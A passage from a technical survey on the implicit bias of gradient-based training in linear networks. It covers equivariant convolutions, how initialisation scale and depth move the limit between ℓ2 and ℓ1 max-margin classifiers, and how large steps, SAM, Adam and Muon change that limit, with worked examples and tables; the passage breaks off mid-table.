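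This theorem concerns the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent may not reach. To test whether it applies to training, Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks on 128 images of two handwritten digits, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 filters of several sizes. For each filter size, the learned predictors and the sums of squares of their weights hardly depended on the number of filters.

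With R input channels (three for colour images), the predictor is a matrix B with d rows and R columns. One filter group, with a size-K filter for each input channel, can produce only matrices of rank at most K, so a network with too few output channels cannot represent every linear predictor. With enough output channels, the penalty again does not depend on their number. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for RK or more output channels and conjecture it for R or more. On 512 colour photographs, the sum of squares changed with the number of output channels when there were fewer than three, then levelled off.

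Two cases have closed forms. For K = 1 the penalty is 2√d times the nuclear norm of B, which favours using the same pattern of weights in every channel, up to a multiple. For K = d it is

2 Σₖ √(Σᵣ |B̂[k, r]|²),

where B̂ is the Fourier transform of each column. The square root joins the channels at each frequency, so the penalty favours a few frequencies that all channels share, but it does not favour using only one channel.

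### Symmetries other than shifts

Circular convolution treats all shifts of its input alike. Shifting the input by one place shifts the layer's output by one place, a property called equivariance. Lawrence and colleagues study linear networks that are equivariant to other groups of symmetries, such as rotations and reflections. The input has one number for each element of a finite group G, and a layer with filter w computes

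h_l(u) = Σᵥ h_{l−1}(uv) w(v),

where uv is the group product. The final layer is an ordinary weighted sum. A network that had to give the same output for every transformed input could compute only a multiple of the average input.

If the order of multiplication in G does not matter, G is equivalent to shifts in one or more dimensions, and the Fourier coefficients are still single numbers. The earlier result still holds, with ‖β̂‖_{2/L} defined by G's Fourier transform. Lawrence and colleagues derive this from Yun and colleagues' theorem, but their statement omits the assumption about the gradient's direction that was restored in the corrected theorem.

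For groups in which order matters, some coefficients are matrices, and a layer multiplies them as matrices. The eight symmetries of a square are an example. Eight weights become four single numbers and one 2 × 2 matrix. Sparsity then also means low rank, and the limiting classifier is a stationary point of the problem that minimises

Σ_ρ d_ρ Σᵢ σᵢ(β̂(ρ))^(2/L)

under the usual margin constraints. Here ρ runs over the coefficients, d_ρ is the number of rows of the matrix β̂(ρ), and the σᵢ are its singular values. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for more than two layers, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the gradients and parameters converge in direction. A version also holds for some infinite groups, including rotations in three dimensions, if the inputs and filters use only a fixed finite set of frequencies.

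They trained three-layer networks on random data for the symmetries of a square. The equivariant network's penalty fell towards the smallest value among all predictors that fit the data, which they computed with a convex relaxation. This is a stronger result than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. An ordinary convolutional network and a fully connected one did not become sparse in this transform. They also trained the three architectures to distinguish handwritten 1s from 5s, using a group that combines shifts of the image with the symmetries of a square, and the equivariant network again had the lowest penalty.

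## Initialisation scale against training accuracy

A depth-2 diagonal network trained for long enough ends at the ℓ1 max-margin classifier however large its starting weights are, as long as that classifier is unique. But with very large starting weights, the network behaves like its linear approximation at the start of training, which for this network leads to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. Moroshko and colleagues showed that both statements are true because they take the limits of training time and initialisation scale in opposite orders. They then worked out what happens between these limits, when the weights of the doubled network β = w₊^L − w₋^L all start at α and training stops at loss ε.

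### The order of the limits

The linear approximation of a network treats its output as a linear function of the change in its weights. Training this approximation is the same as training a linear classifier directly on new features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at initialisation. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two inputs' features. In the doubled depth-2 network, the features of x are 2αx and −2αx, so the tangent kernel is 8α²⟨x, x′⟩. This is a multiple of the ordinary inner product, so the approximation turns towards the same ℓ2 max-margin classifier as direct training, but 8α² times as fast.

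The network is in the kernel regime while it follows this approximation, and enters the rich regime once its weights have moved far enough that the architecture's own penalty determines the direction of β.

Moroshko and colleagues adapt a 2019 theorem of Chizat and colleagues about large initialisations. If the network starts at β = 0 and trains for a fixed time T, its predictions approach those of the linear approximation as α goes to infinity. With squared loss, this holds over all training times at once, but with exponential loss T must be fixed before α grows, because β keeps growing during training and eventually leaves the region where the approximation is accurate.

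The training point (1, 2) shows both limits exactly. At depth 2, the path found earlier is β = 2α²(sinh 4s, sinh 8s), where s is the accumulated loss, so the score is

β₁ + 2β₂ = 2α² sinh(4s)(1 + 4cosh(4s)).

The score equals ln(1/ε), and the ratio r = β₂/β₁ equals 2cosh(4s). Eliminating s gives

ln(1/ε) = α²(1 + 2r)√(r² − 4).

The direction therefore depends only on ln(1/ε)/α². If α goes to infinity at a fixed loss, r tends to 2 and the direction tends to (1, 2). If the loss goes to zero at a fixed α, r goes to infinity and the direction tends to (0, 1). The next table gives the losses at which β reaches three intermediate directions.

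| Direction of β | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.1) | 10⁻¹⁴⁵ | 0.036 | 0.97 |
| (1, 4) | 10⁻¹³⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.73 |
| (1, 20) | 10⁻³⁵⁴³⁴ | 10⁻³⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

If training stops at a loss of 10⁻³, the direction is about (1, 2.3) for α = 1 and (1, 18) for α = 0.1. The α = 1 network is still close to the ℓ2 answer. It could not reach (1, 20) in double-precision arithmetic without special care, because the loss would first fall below the smallest positive number, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and round to zero.

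The doubled network starts at β = 0 for every α, so a large α does not mean a large starting predictor. This differs from direct training, where Xiao and Jia studied large starting predictors.

### Where the kernel regime ends

The boundary depends on how far the weights must move. If w₊ grows from α to α(1 + δ) and w₋ shrinks to α(1 − δ), with δ small, then β is about 2Lα^L δ. The weights therefore change by a fraction of about β/(2Lα^L), and the linear approximation is accurate while β is small compared with α^L. Reaching a loss of ε requires scores of about ln(1/ε), so β must grow in proportion to ln(1/ε).

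In the example, when the loss reaches 10⁻³, the weight behind β₂ has grown by 0.7% if α = 10 and 18-fold if α = 0.1.

Moroshko and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero from this initialisation on any separable data set. They then let α go to infinity and ε to zero together, and find that the limiting classifier depends on how ln(1/ε) compares with α^L.

| Size of ln(1/ε) | Limiting classifier | Extra condition |
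|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than α^L | ℓ2 max-margin | None |
| α^L/μ, with μ constant | Minimises Q_μ under the margin constraints | Stable support vectors |
| Much larger than α^L | ℓ1 max-margin | Stable support vectors |

At depth 2, the penalty in the middle row is

Q_μ(β) = Σᵢ q(βᵢ/μ), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

This is the hyperbolic entropy again, up to scaling. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large μ gives almost the ℓ2 answer. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, so a small μ gives almost the ℓ1 answer. At greater depth, the slope of q is the inverse of the function from the earlier path of β, and the penalty again shifts from ℓ2 to ℓ1 as μ falls.

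The penalty comes directly from the path. At depth 2, βᵢ = 2α² sinh(4Sᵢ), where S is the accumulated negative gradient. Let β̂ be β divided by its lowest score, which is close to ln(1/ε) = α²/μ. Then

arcsinh(β̂ᵢ/2μ) = 4Sᵢ.

The left side is μ times the slope of Q_μ in coordinate i. The right side is a combination of the signed training points with nonnegative coefficients. The equation is the stationarity condition for minimising Q_μ, and it holds on every data set. The remaining KKT condition, that only support vectors have positive coefficients, can fail.

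### When the support vectors change

S includes contributions from the whole of training, even those from points that were support vectors only temporarily. Moroshko and colleagues therefore impose a stability condition. If a point is not a support vector of the limiting classifier, its score must exceed the lowest score by some fixed factor greater than 1, from some time in the kernel regime until training stops.

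Under this condition, such a point contributes almost nothing to S. By the end of the kernel regime, its contribution is at most proportional to ln(1/ε)/α^L, which tends to zero. After that, its share of the gradient shrinks exponentially in ln(1/ε), so its remaining contribution also vanishes as α grows.

The linear approximation satisfies the condition on almost every data set, so a network that violates it must already have left the kernel regime. The kernel regime therefore ends when ln(1/ε) is proportional to α^L, whether or not the condition holds. There is a formula for the behaviour after that point only in the stable case.

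At depth L ≥ 3, the support vectors cannot stay stable throughout training on every data set. For any fixed initialisation scale α, training indefinitely leads to a stationary point of the ℓ_(2/L) problem. If the support vectors stayed stable, the theorem for stable support vectors would imply that training also leads to the ℓ1 max-margin classifier, which is often not a stationary point of that problem.

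For the signed points (1.2, 0) and (1, 1.1), the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, the ℓ1 max-margin classifier and the minimiser of Q_μ for every μ all point along (5.5, 1). Both points are support vectors. At depth 2, training ends in this direction for every initialisation scale α.

At depth 3, however, the ℓ_(2/3) problem has only one stationary point, in direction (1, 0), with (1, 1.1) as its only support vector. For large α, the depth-3 network first reaches direction (5.5, 1) and stays there until ln(1/ε) is about 11α³. Beyond that, β₁ responds so much more strongly to the gradient than β₂ that β could keep this direction only if the point (1.2, 0) pushed β₁ down. A training point's contribution to the gradient cannot change sign, so (1.2, 0) stops being a support vector and β turns towards (1, 0). The direction is about (11, 1) by the time ln(1/ε) reaches 100α³.

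### Simulations with three training points

Moroshko and colleagues trained doubled diagonal networks on constructed data sets, each with three points in three dimensions, and plotted the direction of β on a sphere. They divided each gradient by the loss because plain gradient descent would have stalled, and they kept the step size below 0.001 to stay close to gradient flow.

On the first data set, at depth 2, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 max-margin classifiers differ but have the same support vectors. From large initialisations, β first moved in the direction of the average signed point, then turned to the ℓ2 classifier. It then followed the minimisers of Q_μ as μ fell, until it reached the ℓ1 classifier. The paths for α = 100 and α = 10,000 were indistinguishable. From smaller initialisations, β went more directly to the ℓ1 classifier, without turning to the ℓ2 classifier first.

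β first departed visibly from the ℓ2 classifier at about μ = 0.5 and came close to the ℓ1 classifier at about μ = 0.001. At depth 2, ε = exp(−α²/μ), so these values of μ correspond to the following losses.

| α | Loss when β leaves the ℓ2 classifier | Loss when β nears the ℓ1 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ | about 10^(−4,300,000) |
| 1 | 0.14 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

With α = 1, which the paper regards as a reasonable scale, a network therefore leaves the kernel regime almost immediately but remains far from its limit. Neither of the two classifiers with simple formulas describes the network at any loss people reach in practice. The formula for Q_μ applies in between, but strictly only when α is large and the support vectors are stable.

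On the second data set, the ℓ1 max-margin classifier was not unique, and the initialisation scale α, which normally affects only the path, also affected the final direction. Large initialisations led to the ℓ1 solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and small ones led to the ℓ1 solution with the largest ℓ2 norm.

In the third data set, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 classifiers had different support vectors. The stability condition held until μ fell to about 0.04, where the path of Q_μ minimisers has a kink. Even for very large α, β did not follow the path all the way past the kink, although larger α seemed to keep it on the path a little longer. Moroshko and colleagues leave open whether β would follow the whole path for large enough α.

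At depth 3, on data where the condition fails, runs with large α first went to the ℓ2 classifier. They then stayed near the Q_μ path for a while, but left it and headed towards the ℓ_(2/3) solution, while the path continued to the ℓ1 classifier.

Another experiment used depth-3 networks on two data sets with ten inputs. On ten random points, the ℓ_(2/3) problem had many local optima, and different initialisations led to different ones. From large initialisations, training ended at a local optimum close to the ℓ1 classifier. The other data set had four points, each with a first coordinate of 1 and weaker noise in the other coordinates. Here the ℓ1 and ℓ_(2/3) problems had the same solution, and large initialisations reached it. At depth 3, a large α can therefore help training avoid poor local optima by first leading β along the path towards the ℓ1 classifier. The evidence for this is limited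 to these two small data sets.

### What depth changes

Deeper networks approach the limit at a much less extreme loss. The table shows, for two values of α^L (the scale that matters for β), the loss at which β reaches direction (1, 20) for the point (1, 2).

| Depth | α^L = 1 | α^L = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻³⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.5 |

At depth 2, β₁ keeps growing, roughly as the square root of β₂, so doubling the ratio β₂/β₁ requires about four times the score. At depth 3, β₁ never exceeds 7.7α³, so doubling the ratio late in training requires only about twice the score.

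The difference is much larger when the inputs are nearly equal. With the point (1, 1.1), β₂ is ten times β₁ when β₂ reaches about 2,600α³ at depth 3, compared with 10¹¹α² at depth 2.

This matches the general estimates, which Moroshko and colleagues take from Woodworth and colleagues' analysis of Q. Coming within a relative error δ of the ℓ1 norm requires ln(1/ε)/α^L to grow exponentially in 1/δ at depth 2, but only polynomially at depth 3 or more. The estimates concern the approach to the ℓ1 classifier, which at depth 3 or more is the actual limit only on some data sets.

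Moroshko and colleagues tested the effect of depth on their first data set, where the ℓ1 solution is also optimal for the deeper networks' penalties. At depths 2, 3 and 10, the value of ln(1/ε) needed to bring the ℓ1 norm within 5% of its minimum was proportional to α^L. The theory predicts this for large α, but it also held for small α. The constant of proportionality fell with depth. They also compared the tangent kernel during training with its initial value, and found that deeper networks left the kernel regime at a higher loss.

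### Why not start very close to zero?

A tiny α seems to let β approach an ℓ1 classifier while the loss is still high. In one simulation with α = 0.001, β was already close to one at a loss of 0.9. However, the gradient vanishes at zero, so a network that starts near zero takes time to move away from it.

At depth 2, the weights grow exponentially at first, so the delay increases only like ln(1/α). At depth 3, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the square of its value, and the delay increases like 1/α. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* derives the same two rates for squared loss. Near zero, both losses have an almost constant gradient. For the point (1, 2), gradient flow halves the exponential loss after the following times.

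| α | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.7 | 170 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 | 170,000 |

At depth L, the delay is proportional to 1/α^(L−2). Moroshko and colleagues also cite a result by Shamir that leaving the initial region can take time exponential in the depth. Dividing the gradient by the loss greatly speeds up the end of training, but it does not help here because the loss is still close to 1.

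### Unequal layers and wide networks

So far, α has been the size of every weight. If the two layers start at different sizes, the imbalance matters as well. Azulay and colleagues separated the scale of an initialisation from its shape, meaning the relative size of the layers. They studied the depth-2 network β = u₊ ∘ v₊ − u₋ ∘ v₋, whose two copies start with the same weights u and v. In each coordinate, its path is

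βᵢ = (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) sinh(2Sᵢ),

with the starting weights on the right. The sum of squares takes the place of 2α², and the product uᵢvᵢ does not appear. If one layer starts at 1 and the other at 0.01, the product is the same as when both start at 0.1, but the sum of squares is 50 times as large. For the point (1, 2), the unbalanced network reaches direction (1, 20) only at a loss of about 10⁻¹⁷⁷, while the balanced one reaches it at 3 × 10⁻⁴.

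Azulay and colleagues proved their theorems for squared loss and noted that the analysis extends to the exponential loss.

Width has a similar effect. Suppose each input has k pairs of weights instead of one, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation α, so that βᵢ is a sum of k products. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so βᵢ starts at around α²√k. The squared weights add up, however, and for large k the path of βᵢ is close to kα² sinh(2Sᵢ). With k = 10,000 and α = 0.01, every weight is small and β starts near 0.01, but the loss must still fall to about the same 10⁻¹⁷⁷ for the network to reach (1, 20). Woodworth and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for squared loss and conclude that wide networks can be in the kernel regime even if their initial predictions tend to zero.

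If the starting weights differ between inputs, the kernel regime favours solutions with a small weighted ℓ2 norm, which penalises the coefficients of inputs with larger starting weights less. For example, if the doubled depth-2 network starts at w₊ = w₋ = α(3, 1) and trains on the point (1, 2), β first moves in the direction (9, 2) instead of (1, 2). Its direction still converges to (0, 1), but for α = 1, β₂ overtakes β₁ only when the loss has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁰³.

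### In regression, the start determines the endpoint

With squared loss, β stops growing once it fits the training targets. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow on the doubled network fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution that minimises Q_μ with μ = α^L. Further training does not move it closer to the ℓ1 solution.

When there is only one training point, regression and classification follow the same curve. Regression stops where the score equals the target, and classification passes through that point and continues. Stopping classification at loss ε therefore gives the same β as regression with a target of ln(1/ε). For the point (1, 2) with a target of 1, the equation for r becomes

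1 = α²(1 + 2r)√(r² − 4),

and the depth-2 network ends in direction (1, 2.01) for α = 1, (1, 7.0) for α = 0.1 and (1, 70) for α = 0.01.

In direct training, gradient flow finds the exact solution whose weights are closest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that for the doubled network, the same rule gives the correct endpoint in the limits of very large and very small α, but not in between. With α = 0.1, for example, the closest weights that fit the point (1, 2) produce direction (1, 19), whereas gradient flow ends at (1, 7.0).

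The distance rule also understates how small α must be to get close to the ℓ1 solution. Its penalty approaches the ℓ1 norm polynomially as α shrinks, while Q at depth 2 requires an exponentially small α. By contrast, a polynomially large α is enough to get close to the ℓ2 solution. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry explains why it had been hard to show the rich limit clearly in matrix factorisation experiments. At depth 3 or more, a polynomially small α is enough for Q to get close to the ℓ1 norm.

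The shape of the initialisation can also affect the solution that training reaches in regression. At depth 2, this effect disappears as α goes to zero, and training approaches the ordinary ℓ1 solution. In deeper networks the effect remains, through the weighted ℓ1 norms described earlier. *Gradient Flow Dynamics* derives the weights in these norms for layers that start at different sizes. Each input has two weights, one for positive and one for negative βᵢ, and each weight is the time the coordinate would take to grow large in that direction under a constant unit gradient. If the initialisation lets a coordinate grow large sooner in one direction, its penalty in that direction is lower.

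The choice of penalty weights can change which inputs the network uses. In an example with four inputs and two training points, the ordinary ℓ1 solution uses inputs 3 and 4. Halving the penalty on input 1 gives a solution that uses inputs 1 and 4.

Yun and colleagues prove a similar result for their wider class of networks, without assuming that training fits the data. A convolutional network trained on squared loss therefore favours solutions with few frequencies only if its initial weights are small, and approaches a weighted ℓ2 solution if they are large.

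Fully connected networks depend on the start too, although their classification limit does not. Azulay and colleagues show that a balanced depth-2 network minimises

‖β‖₂^(3/2) − (3/2)‖β(0)‖₂^(−1/2)⟨β(0), β⟩

among the exact solutions, where β(0) is the starting predictor. As β(0) shrinks to zero, this approaches the smallest ℓ2 norm. If β starts in direction (3, 1) with length 0.01 and the data are again (1, 2) with target 1, training ends 6° away from (1, 2). With a starting length of 0.0001, it ends 0.6° away. In classification, the angle would tend to zero from either start.

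Most of these regression results are for gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* extends the description of the endpoint to finite steps at any depth. The endpoint still minimises a penalty determined by the starting weights, but the penalty now uses a corrected version of those weights. The correction depends on the whole training path and vanishes as the steps shrink.

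## Finite steps, noise and other optimisers

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient flow. In practice, people train with finite steps, random batches of data and optimisers such as Adam. Some of these differences don't change the limiting classifier, while others change it even when the linear classifier is trained directly.

### Large steps

The loss falls at every step when the step size η is small, but with a larger η training often enters the edge of stability, where the curvature of the loss hovers around 2/η and the loss goes up and down while falling in the long run. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that direct training on the logistic loss converges to the ℓ2 max-margin direction with any constant step size, assuming that the support vectors span the data and have positive multipliers. The loss falls like 1/t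 and the error in direction like 1/ln t, as with small steps, but the constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with η.

The step size η stops mattering because the steps effectively shrink. As β grows along the max-margin direction, the slope of the loss at every support vector falls roughly like 1/t. The part of β perpendicular to that direction therefore follows gradient descent on a fixed convex function, with steps that also shrink like 1/t, and converges to that function's minimiser for any η. For the signed points (1, 2) and (1, −1), this minimiser is the offset of 0.231 found earlier.

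The exponential loss has no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues give a family of two-point data sets on which gradient descent with large steps diverges. One of these data sets has the signed points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), and its max-margin direction is (1, 0). With η = 4, the first two steps from β = (0, 1) are as follows.

| Step | β, logistic loss | β, exponential loss | Value of the exponential loss |
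|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3.09 |
| 1 | (0.80, −0.85) | (2.47, −8.40) | 2,718 |
| 2 | (1.55, 0.74) | (2,177, 10,865) | about 10⁴⁵³⁰ |

Under both losses the second entry changes sign at each step, but under the logistic loss its swings get smaller. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a misclassified point can push β only a limited distance. Under the exponential loss, the push grows exponentially with the size of the mistake.

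In a factorised network, the gradient also depends on the size of the weights, so the bounded slope of the loss no longer limits the length of a step. For example, with the score uv, a single training point, the logistic loss and η = 3, gradient descent from u = 2 and v = −2 takes the loss from 4 to 15 to 61, and it keeps growing. From this start, as from the other cancelling starts, gradient flow only shrinks the weights to zero.

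For fully connected networks, the shrinking steps in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, which a line search can supply, avoid the problem. Finite steps still break the balance law, but only by a limited amount. Each step lowers the loss by at least half of η times the squared gradient length, and the step size η is at most 1, so the sum of η² times the squared gradient length is at most twice the initial loss. This sum limits the total error in the balance law, which becomes negligible as the norms of the weight matrices go to infinity. The prescribed steps are probably much shorter than necessary late in training, because the curvature bound ignores how the loss surface flattens as the loss falls.

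### Diagonal networks with large or noisy steps

In direct training, stochastic gradient descent with any batch size has the same ℓ2 bias as full-batch gradient descent, according to a 2019 result cited in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025).

For diagonal networks, the most detailed results on large steps and noise are for squared loss only. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, start the two layers at √2α and zero, which gives the same path of β as the doubled network. If training converges to an exact fit, the endpoint nearly minimises the hyperbolic entropy again, but with a separate effective initialisation for each coordinate:

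αᵢ² = α² exp(−Σₖ q(ηgᵢ(k))), where q(z) = −ln|1 − z²|.

Here gᵢ(k) is entry i of the gradient at step k. Each factor comes from how the imbalance between the two layers changes at each step.

For moderate steps, q is positive, so the effective initialisation is smaller than the real one. Large steps would bring the solution closer to the smallest ℓ1 norm if the effective initialisation shrank equally in all coordinates. But as α goes to zero, the penalty approaches a multiple of Σᵢ ln(1/αᵢ)|βᵢ|, so coordinates with larger gradients receive a larger penalty, and these can be the ones a sparse solution needs. In a test with 20 examples and 30 inputs, 3 of them relevant, Even and colleagues found that larger steps improved the test error of stochastic gradient descent but worsened that of full-batch gradient descent.

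Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, show that a second correction, which Even and colleagues had treated as negligible, can matter when steps are large. It adds a linear term ½⟨D, β⟩ to the penalty, where Dᵢ is the sum over all steps of

ln|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z, with z = ηgᵢ.

This expression changes sign with the gradient, but q does not. For example, two steps with z = 0.5 and z = −0.5 add 0.58 to the sum of q but nothing to D. D therefore grows early in training, while each gradient entry keeps its sign, and stops growing once the gradients alternate in sign at the edge of stability, where the sum of q can keep growing. Depending on its direction, D can favour the sparse solution or work against it, so large steps do not always harm sparsity in full-batch training.

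Neither paper covers a classification loss. At depth 2, a finite change in the effective initialisation should not change the ℓ1 limit if that limit is unique, but it could affect the path throughout any practical training run.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find weights around which the loss stays low. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The ℓ2 version perturbs the weights w by ρ∇/‖∇‖₂, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights. The ℓ∞ version perturbs every weight by ρ times the sign of its gradient entry.

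Moon and colleagues analyse both versions in the limit of small steps, with the logistic loss. At depth 1, both converge to the ℓ2 max-margin direction on almost every separable data set, for any ρ and any initialisation. With a single training example, this happens because the perturbation lowers the example's score but the gradient still points along the same input, so only the speed changes.

At depth 2, the perturbation of one layer changes the gradient of the other. Suppose that both layers of a diagonal network start at the same positive vector a, and that there is one training point x with positive entries. Raising the loss means shrinking the weights, so the ℓ∞ version subtracts ρ from each weight before computing the gradient. After a rescaling of time, weights above ρ obey

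daᵢ/dt = xᵢ(aᵢ − ρ).

A weight grows exponentially if it starts above ρ, stays at ρ if it starts there, and falls to zero if it starts below ρ. These are the results for the point (1, 2) and ρ = 1:

| Start of each layer | Gradient flow | ℓ∞ version of SAM |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | β → 0 |

In the last row, the network unlearns what it had, and its loss rises to ln 2. At greater depth, ρ also affects which surviving coordinate dominates. When all three layers of a depth-3 network start at (3.5, 2), the products to compare under gradient flow are 1 × 3.5 and 2 × 2, and the network ends at (0, 1). Under the ℓ∞ version they are 1 × 2.5 and 2 × 1, and it ends at (1, 0).

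The ℓ2 version is the one people normally use. At depth 2 its limit is the ℓ1 max-margin direction, as for gradient flow, if the loss goes to zero and β converges in direction. What happens before the limit can be very different. In rescaled time, the relative growth rate of βᵢ is

2xᵢ(1 − ρxᵢ/n), with n = √2 ‖x ∘ a‖₂.

When n is large, the coordinate with the largest input grows fastest, as in gradient flow. When n is small, the second factor slows the growth of coordinates with large inputs, so a coordinate with a smaller input can grow faster. The predictor therefore relies on minor coordinates first and shifts to larger ones as n grows, which Moon and colleagues call sequential feature amplification.

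They prove that three regimes exist when every weight starts at α. For the point (1, 2), the boundaries between them lie at about 0.52ρ and 0.95ρ.

| Start α | Path of β |
|---|---|
| Below 0.52ρ | Shrinks to zero |
| Between 0.52ρ and 0.95ρ | β₁ has the higher growth rate at first, β₂ later |
| Above 0.95ρ | β₂ has the higher growth rate throughout |

The middle regime can last longer than any real training run. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.55, β is about (4.4, 0.03) when the loss reaches 0.01, whereas gradient flow from the same start gives about (0.75, 1.9) at that loss. β₂ overtakes β₁ only after the loss has fallen below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so the limit theorem, though correct here, is almost no use for predicting the classifier one would get in practice.

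The proofs of the three regimes cover one training point and two equal layers. Moon and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with several points, finite steps and deeper diagonal networks.

### Adam

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of that entry's recent size. It keeps running averages m of the gradients and v of their squares, and changes each weight by −ηm/(√v + κ), where κ is a small stability constant, often 10⁻⁸. If κ is zero and each gradient uses the full data set, m/√v is close to the sign of the gradient, so all weights move at about the same speed. Direct training with this version of Adam converges to the max-margin classifier for the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry of β. For the point (1, 2), that classifier is (1, 1).

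A positive κ eventually restores the ℓ2 margin. The gradients shrink to zero with the loss, so κ comes to dominate the denominator, and the update becomes ordinary gradient descent with step size η/κ. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* works out how long this takes for full-batch Adam with small κ and step sizes proportional to 1/tᵃ.

| Step size | Updates become gradient-like | β reaches a fixed, higher ℓ2 margin |
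|---|---|---|
| 1/tᵃ, with ⅓ < a < 1 | After a power of ln(1/κ) | After a power of 1/κ |
| 1/t | After a power of 1/κ | After a time exponential in a power of 1/κ |

The target in the last column must exceed the ℓ2 margin of every ℓ∞-optimal classifier. When the updates become gradient-like, β is still nearly ℓ∞-optimal and already has a length of order ln(1/κ). To change direction, it must move a similar distance, but from then on the distance it moves grows only logarithmically with the accumulated step size.

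In a rough calculation for the point (1, 2) with κ = 10⁻⁸, the gradient falls to the size of κ when β is near (6, 6). Later steps add multiples of (1, 2), and β reaches about (12, 18) when the loss is near 10⁻²¹. The ratio β₂/β₁ is then 1.5, halfway between 1 for the ℓ∞ answer and 2 for the ℓ₂ answer. So for most practical purposes, full-batch Adam on this data behaves like an ℓ∞ method.

Small batches can remove the ℓ∞ bias even when κ = 0. Baek and colleagues study Adam in this case, with one training point per step, in cyclic order. The average v is then taken over squares of individual gradients instead of squares of the full gradient. In their special data sets, all entries of an input have the same magnitude, which may differ between inputs. This makes v nearly equal in all coordinates, so dividing by its square root only rescales the step. The classifier converges to the ℓ2 max-margin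 direction, provided that the loss goes to zero, the step sizes decay like 1/tᵃ with ⅔ < a ≤ 1, and the memory of the gradient average is no longer than that of the average of squares.

On other data, the classifier generally maximises neither margin. Baek and colleagues analyse an approximation to Adam for very long averages of the squared gradients. They find that it maximises a margin whose norm depends on the data, assuming that the weights and updates converge in direction. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, still maximises the ℓ∞ margin at every batch size if the average is long enough.

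### Muon

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices. Without momentum, its ideal version replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix with 1. In direct training this leads to the max-margin classifier for the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A vector β has only one singular value, so for a single-output linear classifier ideal Muon is gradient descent with steps of fixed length. When the weights form a matrix, the max-margin classifiers for the spectral and Frobenius norms can differ.

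Computing singular values exactly is slow, so practical Muon divides the gradient G by ‖G‖ + κ, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, and then applies a polynomial a few times to push the singular values towards 1. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove that with a fixed number of these iterations and a fixed positive κ, direct training converges to the Frobenius max-margin classifier, as gradient descent does. The result requires separable data and a small enough constant step size. For the logistic loss, it also covers momentum.

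Muon divides the gradient G by ‖G‖ + κ, which approaches κ as the gradient vanishes. It then applies a polynomial that is almost linear near zero, so each update is a gradient step plus an error of order ‖G‖². These errors have a finite sum, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of those from gradient descent while both go to infinity.

Their simplest example starts from zero weights and has one training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The table below gives the limiting ratio of the two diagonal weights.

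| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 |
| Ideal Muon | 1 |
| One iteration of a cubic polynomial, κ = 0 | 1.57 |
| Five iterations of the usual quintic polynomial, κ = 0 | 0.62 |
| Five iterations of the usual quintic polynomial, κ > 0 | 2 |

Removing κ is therefore not enough to recover the spectral margin. For the cubic polynomial and exponential loss, letting the number of iterations grow like ln t with step sizes proportional to 1/t is enough, even with κ fixed. For the usual quintic polynomial, the only recovery theorem ties κ to the size of the gradient and a random number at each step, and the case of fixed κ is open.

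### Choosing the geometry of the layers

Mirror flow described factorised gradient flow earlier, with a potential on β. One can also run mirror flow on the layer parameters themselves, which changes the optimiser and the architecture separately. Jacobs and Montúfar prove a limit theorem for this combination in homogeneous networks, including linear ones, trained on the exponential loss. They use the potential

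φ(w) = (1/p)‖w‖_p^p + (λ/2)‖w‖₂², with p ≥ 2.

Once the total loss is below 1, w converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ‖w‖_p subject to yₙ⟨P(w), xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

A separate proof gives the same result for the hyperbolic entropy on w, with the ℓ1 norm. It rewrites each weight as a difference of squares and applies Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient flow.

The implied penalty now depends on both choices. In a diagonal network, applying the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to |w₁ᵢ|^p, …, |w_Lᵢ|^p shows that the cheapest layers for β cost

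L Σᵢ |βᵢ|^(p/L).

Only the ratio p/L affects which β has the lowest penalty. For the point (1, 2), the lowest-penalty directions are as follows.

| Norm on the layers | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
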